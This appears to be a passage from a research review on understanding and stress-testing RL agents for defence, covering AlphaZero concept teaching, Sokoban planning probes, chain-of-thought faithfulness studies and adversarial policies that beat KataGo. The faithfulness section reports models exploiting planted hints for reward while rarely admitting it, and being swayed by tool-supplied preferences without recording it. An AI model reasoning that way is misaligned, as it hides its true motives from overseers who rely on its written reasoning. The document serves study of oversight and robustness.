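The other filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these directions:

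novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching filter and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

A high novelty score means that human games represent an idea less well than AlphaZero's games do. Experts may already have thought of the idea, and the grandmasters in the study solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching. The score is still better evidence of novelty than the curiosity reward in the NATO wargaming study, because it compares the agent's play with a record of human play.

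### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom hold or have held a world title. Each studied three or four concepts, without names or descriptions. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles at random to the first and final tests, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

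| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The 2023 version gives the last score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The percentages make the gains look more precise than they are, because for three of the four players one puzzle changes the score by about eight percentage points.

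Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the usual formula gives at least about 0.3 for any whole-number changes that fit those counts. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

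The study also had no comparison group. The grandmasters may have improved because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for strange moves in general, rather than because they had learned particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. They controlled for a similar effect in the student networks by training some on random positions. Showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's play in random positions would have separated the two explanations for people as well.

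Matching AlphaZero's answer is also an imperfect test of good chess. In one endgame that was heading for a draw, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves kept the draw safe while giving a human opponent chances to make mistakes. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its training did not reward setting problems for a weaker opponent. In other puzzles, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which was marked wrong. The scores may therefore understate what the players learned in some cases and penalise sound judgement in others.

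### One concept learned and one missed

The grandmaster who studied one of the concepts solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, using short-term threats. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3.

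The detour seems to waste a move, but it leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it weakens the king's defences. In one continuation White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that players normally avoid, and comes out ahead. If the pawn were still on its starting square, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained how the pawn would help White's attack.

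In the later test, the same player found a bishop move that would push an enemy rook into a passive position, and another that stopped an enemy pawn from advancing. Neither move looks like the bishop's detour, so the player had apparently learned something more general than a single trick, although two puzzles are very little evidence.

It is less clear what the player had learned. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in the examples is not obvious to people, and that their own descriptions may miss part of it. To clarify the concept, they measured its links to concepts that people have labelled, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. Without such words, a pilot who had learned a tactic from examples might fly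 it well but be unable to explain the reasons for it in a manual or to an accident investigator.

Another concept involved giving up material for space and active pieces. In the first test, the grandmaster chose the same pawn advance as AlphaZero, but missed the quiet queen move and slow pawn advance that were meant to follow. The answer still counted as correct. In a later puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster rejected this move because Black could keep an extra pawn by moving a rook. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook was badly placed there, and White continued to push the pawn, weakening Black's position.

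Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept, and suggest that teaching it may take more examples. They think human players give more weight to material and king safety, which makes such plans hard to accept. The case shows that matching an agent's first action is a poor test of understanding. A reviewer who agrees with an aircraft's first turn may still be completely wrong about what it will do next.

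### Human concepts in deeper layers

A study of another chess program suggests that human concepts may fade in the layers closest to the decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 18 layers and 270 million weights. It plays at grandmaster level without search and learned chess by sequence prediction, not RL. The researchers probed it for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre. In early layers the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time, but by layer 15 accuracy had dropped to 50–65%. Guessing would score about 50%, because the researchers paired positions that contained a concept with positions that did not.

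Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between playing well and representing chess as people do. Alternatively, the last layers, which have to produce a move, may discard information about the centre once earlier layers have used it, or the information may survive in a form that these probes miss. The results for AlphaZero suggest that the decline is not universal. Schut and colleagues used puzzles from the same collection, and their vectors held for at least 90% of the test data in AlphaZero's final layers. The two programs differ in design and training, so it is hard to say which is the better guide to a military agent.

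Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions. Concept vectors trained on ordinary chess lost between 4 and 11 percentage points of accuracy, somewhat less than the 10–20% drop reported in the paper's summary. Probes used to monitor an agent would likewise become less reliable in unfamiliar situations, when a supervisor would need them most.

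### Plans inside agents that do not search

Schut and colleagues obtained rejected plans from AlphaZero's search. Many RL agents, including Lockheed Martin's in the AlphaDogfight Trials, act on their policy networks alone, without a search that would produce such plans. However, recent work shows that researchers may be able to read a plan from the network itself.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board alone. Drawn as arrows on the board,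 the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets before the agent had moved the boxes. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before acting.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent used these plans. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution and added concept vectors to the agent's activations to make it take the long one. This worked in 56% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer and the type of puzzle, while random vectors of similar size worked in 4% to 34%. The intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the plan inside the network changes what the agent does.

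In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how an agent of the same type plans. Its network stores information in 96 channels, each a grid of activations matching the board. They found that 59 of these channels hold future moves. Erasing the information these 59 carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

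The network extends each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and cancel its last few steps, so another route can replace it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 puzzle after Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. Few explanations of RL agents have passed such a demanding test, though the team could not interpret 21 of the network's channels.

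A similar reading of a combat aircraft's network could show an operator where the agent was heading before it turned, which would help the operator decide whether to override it. But Sokoban is a favourable case, because the agent sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance, there is no opponent, and the activations correspond closely to the squares. The researchers also knew in advance what a plan would look like, whereas an unfamiliar tactic might depend on a concept that nobody thought to probe for.

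Probes can also recover planning information from language models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that models trained on example plans represent whether an action is valid, and that this information is easiest to read from about the middle layers onwards. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why an agent prefers one valid action to another.

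### Obstacles to using the method in defence

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people have studied it for centuries and ratings measure players' skill. Defence has no equally settled measure of skill.

Neither of Schut and colleagues' filters checks whether a concept is sound. This is a serious problem because, as *AI Finds A Way* points out, the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. For example, if an air combat simulator leaves out debris, an agent might learn to destroy its opponents at very close range and fly straight on. A student network could learn this habit easily, and human pilots would hardly ever have shown it, so it could pass both filters. The programme would then teach pilots a habit that is safe only in the simulator. A defence user would have to test each concept outside the simulator that produced it before teaching it.

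The novelty filter also needs a large record of expert human play. Chess databases contain huge numbers of grandmaster games, but real air battles between modern fighters are rare. Exercises provide more data, but their safety rules prohibit head-on gun attacks, so the filter would label this familiar tactic as new. Without a search tree, engineers would have to produce the rejected plans themselves, for example by restarting the simulator and forcing the agent to do something else.

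The experts' time is also limited. The grandmasters had a fixed amount, and Schut and colleagues think that more might have led to deeper insights. Staff officers or test pilots could study an agent's concepts before approving it, but learning them might take weeks, which would be harder to justify if engineers updated the software often.

More interactive teaching might make better use of that time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a superhuman concept through conversation, giving examples and setting quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. Researchers would then test whether the person could recognise the concept in new positions.

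Predicting where the tactic will fail would be more useful to a military reviewer. After studying examples of a missile evasion, a pilot could write down which missile speeds, ranges or angles should defeat it, and engineers could test those conditions. If the pilot's predictions were right more often than those of a pilot who had not seen the examples, the teaching would have given testers some of the knowledge they need to choose trials.

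## Agents that write out their reasoning

AlphaZero cannot describe its plans, so the grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples. The leading language models write out intermediate steps in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers use RL to make those steps more useful. If a planning system built on such a model proposed a strange attack, a staff officer could read the reasoning that preceded the proposal.

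### Training on checkable results

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In RL terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the network gives each possible token. Developers choose tasks whose results software can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. A common version of the training has three steps:

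1. The model writes several responses to the same problem, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A checker gives 1 to every response with the right answer and 0 to the others.
3. The training procedure makes the tokens in the better-scoring responses more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that mid-2023 results first gave the company confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

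Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected reward for a problem x with correct answer y as

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible reasoning text z. The text affects the reward only by making the right answer more or less likely. Suppose a shopper buys three notebooks at $4 and two pens at $2. A response that adds 12 and 4 to get 16 earns a reward of 1. So does one that adds up the wrong prices, or writes nonsense, and then answers 16. AlphaGo's training reinforced blunders in games it won, and this training reinforces bad steps in the same way. Nothing in the reward requires the written steps to be the ones that produced the answer.

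### The appeal of a readable plan

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning in human language a "unique opportunity" for AI safety, because people can check it for an intent to misbehave. It adds that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee it. If a written plan faithfully reflected an agent's reasoning, testers could see which conditions a tactic depends on, operators could better judge whether surprising behaviour is a fault, and investigators would have the rationale that the logs of other RL agents lack.

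Reading the reasoning takes time, however. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions, and the median length of their reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 2.5 to 11.5 minutes per question. That delay is acceptable when reviewing a campaign plan but far too long in a dogfight.

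### Planted hints

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they treat the hint as the cause and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is

responses that acknowledge the hint / responses that the hint changed

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further RL that rewarded results raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When RL taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. This last figure is the most worrying for oversight, because exploits are what a reviewer most needs to find in the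 reasoning.

Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using the same six categories of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers. Young classified the reasoning in two ways. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words and sent only the cases where it found none to a panel of three models.

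| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
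| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap in the professor's row suggests that the reasoning usually mentioned the professor but often gave other reasons for the answer. A staff officer could easily miss this in a plan that cites a general's opinion and then appears to reach the same conclusion independently.

By the single judge's count, acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size predicted them poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These rates are therefore not a fixed property of a model, and an armed force could not apply a published rate to its own system.

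An operator who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither.

The newest measurements, from August 2026, concern agents that gather information for themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, putting identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a retrieved email. They counted how often the models' reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through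 a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a preference affects an answer without appearing in the reasoning as a motive:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

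If half the answers follow the preference and a fifth of those record the decision, 40% of all answers are tailored without a record. The weaker result is more relevant to a military planning agent, which would receive most of its information through tools, including sensor feeds, databases and intelligence reports.

Tests with planted hints check only whether a model omits the hint, which the researchers already know about. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which models answered yes when asked whether X is greater than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two chains of thought must have justified a false answer.

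### Hard tasks and necessary steps

Defenders of written reasoning reply that a model has to reason in text when a task is hard enough. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation may not fit unless the model writes down intermediate results. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

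*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning steps it writes out. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. In one version they changed a number, and in others they inserted a false claim or a misleading analogy. The table shows the results for Gemma 2, a small model from Google.

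| Type of task | Accuracy without alterations | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on the text. In arithmetic, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the altered step. The kind of alteration also mattered. In one multi-step arithmetic task, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while changing words did so at most 24.2% of the time. Jia and Mu also point out that an answer can depend on the text even when the text does not describe everything the network computed.

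Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how RL affects the dependence of a model's answer on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with that after the full text. If the answer was already settled at the start, the rest of the text had no causal importance. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 of them, and on 17 it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

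The two studies support the defenders' reply, but only for tasks that are hard for the model. Planning a campaign is probably hard enough today, but handling a routine network alert may not be. A more capable model will need to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks, so an upgrade could remove this protection from the same planning problem. The reasoning a model has to write down may also leave out its motive. For example, it might need to write down fuel calculations to plan a raid, but not why it preferred that target.

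Yu and colleagues also found that both measures rose when they briefly trained the model to imitate good examples of reasoning before RL, and when they rewarded the measures directly. The second method matched the accuracy of ordinary RL.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Written reasoning does not help an operator who cannot follow it, even if it is faithful. Sullivan and Koller collect several examples of text that is hard to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 found fragments such as "Ear illusions" among stray punctuation marks. A milder case is a style that users of Anthropic's models call Claudish, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge.

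Sullivan and Koller argue that the same gap in the reward that permits unfaithful steps also lets a model's language drift away from human language. They prove that RL on results alone allows this drift to grow arbitrarily large, while training a model to imitate written examples limits it. They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems with each method. To test how easy the reasoning was to follow, they had other language models guess the final answer from part of it, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning learned through RL was harder to follow, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, but Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so RL mostly taught it to stop after answering.

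This fits the hypothesis that language drifts when RL teaches new skills, but three models and one set of problems are weak evidence. The answers could also be hard to guess because the reasoning is muddled, even if every word keeps its usual meaning. Copies of Llama or Gemma that had gone through separate RL runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation were. That result is more troubling for anyone who hopes to use one model to read another's reasoning.

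Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that developers therefore cannot keep reasoning readable without losing performance. The proof does not establish that much, because its measure of drift includes the final answers. Suppose people solve a problem 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the steps that people write but answers correctly 99% of the time. Its drift is

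0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.01) = 0.14

If its accuracy rises to 99.99%, the drift rises to 0.60, although the steps are as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the model writes out people's steps, which lead to a wrong answer, and then gives the right answer, the steps no longer mean what they did. That is a fair point, but it describes text that is unfaithful rather than unreadable.

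The experimental evidence is mixed on whether making reasoning more readable reduces performance. DeepSeek's developers made their model's reasoning more readable by penalising mixed languages, which reduced performance somewhat, whereas Yu and colleagues' extra rewards did not reduce accuracy. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training that keeps a strong model's reasoning easier for a weaker model to predict. It preserves linking phrases such as "This gives", which ordinary RL made rarer. However, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning may be coherent from line to line and still skip critical steps that only a strong model can fill in.

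Models may also write out less of their reasoning. In *AI models are becoming unknowable*, Mills (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says that this was unintentional. Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

### Language models and cyber defenders

A language model is too slow to direct a cyber defence agent at every step, and relying on one in operation creates security risks. Some researchers therefore use one only during training, as Mukherjee and colleagues did to choose reward values. In *Ask the Expert* (October 2026), Martinez, Satyam and colleagues used a language model to advise defenders learning CAGE 1 and CAGE 2. At intervals, their software selected up to 20 recent situations in which an attack had spread to another machine. It sent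 these to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommended an action for each machine, such as analysing it, removing the attacker or restoring it. The defender received a bonus of up to 0.01 in its training reward when its own choice in such a situation matched the advice. The researchers discarded the language model after training.

In CAGE 2 the advised defenders finished with an average score of −17.9 against the B-line attacker, compared with −21.5 for defenders trained without advice. Against Meander the scores were −28.6 and −30.4. The advice helped more early in training. The software also gave the full bonus for restoring any newly compromised machine that the language model's latest reply had not mentioned. Martinez and colleagues did not test that rule on its own, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the model.

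They scored the defenders only on reward, and did not ask the language model to explain the defenders' actions or test any explanations. The advice records what training encouraged, but it does not show why the trained defender acts as it does, because the defender could forgo the bonus and its policy is an ordinary neural network.

### Explanations from the agent and from an observer

When a language model writes out its reasoning before acting, the text goes back into the network as input, so a written step can influence the action. Researchers can check whether it did by altering the step and seeing whether the action changes. An explanation from a second model that watches the agent cannot have caused the action, because the agent would have acted the same way without it. Such an explanation is closer to Fan Hui's commentary on move 37, which could be right about the position without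 describing anything inside AlphaGo.

An observer can still be useful because it can describe a fast agent that writes nothing, and developers can train the observer to write clearly without affecting the agent's performance. But its account depends on the data it receives. An observer with only a log of the Cardiffuni agent's actions in CAGE 2 might well report a strategy of evicting attackers, as the human researchers did, and miss that nearly all of the agent's Remove actions were useless.

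The explanations in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* helped people predict an agent's next action, but an explanation can do that without identifying the action's cause. *Would this change your answer?* uses a stricter test, in which researchers change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Engineers could test a cyber defender in the same way. Suppose an observer writes that the agent restored a server because of an alert from a neighbouring machine. The engineers can delete the alert, rerun the agent from the same state and see whether it still restores the server. If it does, the alert was not necessary for the decision, and the operator should not rely on that explanation.

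## Training opponents to expose hidden weaknesses

Deleting an alert and rerunning a cyber defender tests an explanation that somebody has already proposed. Testers can also look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of by training a second agent, called an adversarial policy, against the agent under test, called the victim. They freeze the victim so that it stops learning, reward the adversarial policy only for beating it, and then study how the adversarial policy wins.

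Self-play tests an agent only against play like its own. In an idealised form, it converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training may not get there. It can fail in games like rock-paper-scissors, where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some researchers have argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as players get stronger, which would leave a very strong program with few weaknesses.

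The standard measure of weakness is exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v

where u(π′, π) is the average result of an opponent π′ against the policy π, the maximum is over all possible opponents, and v is the result that perfect play guarantees. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let the players take each colour equally often, so that v is 0.5. An opponent that wins 97% of its games then proves that the exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so an adversarial policy gives only a lower limit.

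### The attack on KataGo

In 2020 Adam Gleave and others used adversarial policies to beat simulated robots. The robots performed worse than people, so it was unclear whether stronger agents would have the same weakness. To find out, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

The attackers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The attackers also assumed that KataGo would not change during the attack.

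The attacker learned from tree search, as AlphaZero did. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it could plan around the moves KataGo was likely to play. The attacker started with a random network, which would have lost almost every game to the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, and moved to a stronger version each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold.

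Developers of Go programs measure search in visits. On each visit, the search follows one path down the tree of possible continuations and evaluates the position it reaches. With a single visit, the program plays from its network alone. Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they trained a new attacker against the protected program, it found a different weakness.

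A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often falls only one move before KataGo loses the ring, so a supervisor who relied on it would have almost no warning.

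The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits it won 72% of 50 games, though with so few games the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%. A search of that size takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

The attacker itself is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied its games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

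### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differed only by the stone that determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Retraining KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results locate the problem but do not explain what the network computes there. A stronger test would alter those channels and check whether KataGo then defends the ring, much as Bush and colleagues altered the plans of their Sokoban agent.

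KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed a more specific explanation, which luigi quotes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. A group is safe from capture if it has two eyes, which are empty points that it encloses. Wu suspects that the network in effect counts eyes by following a group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network may count the same eye several times and treat a ring with one eye as if it had two or more. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* adds that this would explain the network's certainty, because groups with at least two eyes almost always survive.

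Wu estimates that such a shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method. This explanation fits how KataGo fails but remains a hypothesis.

Wu also suggested that the type of network might contribute to the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by training a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but at 65,536 visits it still lost 78% of games to an attacker that had received further training against it, so convolution is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which an agent may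 never meet an opponent that aims for positions that expose the weakness.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker lost all 50 test games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. But after researchers trained the attacker further against the new versions, it started winning again.

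| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the special training | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May 2023 figures come from Wang and colleagues. Those for the two later versions come from Tseng and colleagues, except the 27%, which is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The table shows that about 18 months of training on known examples had not removed the flaw. It is not evidence that KataGo was getting weaker, because each later version faced a differently trained attacker.

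Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacker got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo needed to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade it. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but won fewer when KataGo searched more.

The researchers then ran a longer contest of nine rounds. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved victim. The final victim beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds but still lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. All of these attackers used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside in ways a person would find minor. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning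 the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily.

Progress since then is harder to judge. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In games that started from positions already containing a ring, this network lost to the original attacker 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. This is a real improvement, but the attacker had trained against KataGo, not the new network, and KataGo's retrained versions had also done well against the original attacker.

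KataGo moved to transformer networks in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No one appears to have published an attack on these networks. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This remark is weaker evidence than a measured win rate, so it is unclear whether the newest versions still have the flaw.

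The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an RL attacker that looked for errors in a decoder, the software that works out which faults have occurred in a quantum computer. Retraining the decoder cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then found a different weak point.

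### Average strength and sound judgement

Two human wins show how little KataGo's average strength revealed about its worst decisions. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds per move (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). Commentators had expected Shin to lose. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. A rating based on ordinary games would predict Shin's result fairly well, but it would not predict Pelrine's at all.

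Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw. Wu had already found that several Go programs often misjudged groups that loop back on themselves, but people had missed that an opponent could steer an ordinary game into such a position almost every time. When testing reveals a rare error, a military reviewer should therefore ask whether an enemy could cause it on purpose.

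Once the attacker had produced examples, people understood the weakness quickly. An expert could carry out the attack, and novices could learn to defend against it. An amateur can see KataGo's mistake with rings, while people still argue about why move 37 was strong. Operators can therefore use adversarial testing to find where an opaque strategy fails, even if nobody can explain why it usually works.

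### An enemy without a copy of the agent

An enemy may not have a copy of the agent it wants to beat, and without one it cannot play millions of training games against the agent or predict its replies during a search. It might get a copy by capturing an aircraft, stealing the software or buying an exported version. Otherwise it would have to build a substitute and hope that an attack that works on the substitute also works on the real agent.

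The attacker trained to beat the Go program KataGo won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, without further training. People did much better once they understood the tactic. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players used rings to beat several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. Secrecy seems to protect an agent better against an automated attack tuned to a copy than against a tactic that a person can understand and adapt.

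Those programs had all learned the same game by similar methods. A military agent and an enemy's substitute would probably differ in their simulators, rewards and sensors, which should make transfer less likely. An enemy's success also depends on how often it can experiment. An attacker on a computer network can try many approaches at little risk, but a pilot testing a theory about an enemy aircraft may not survive a mistake.

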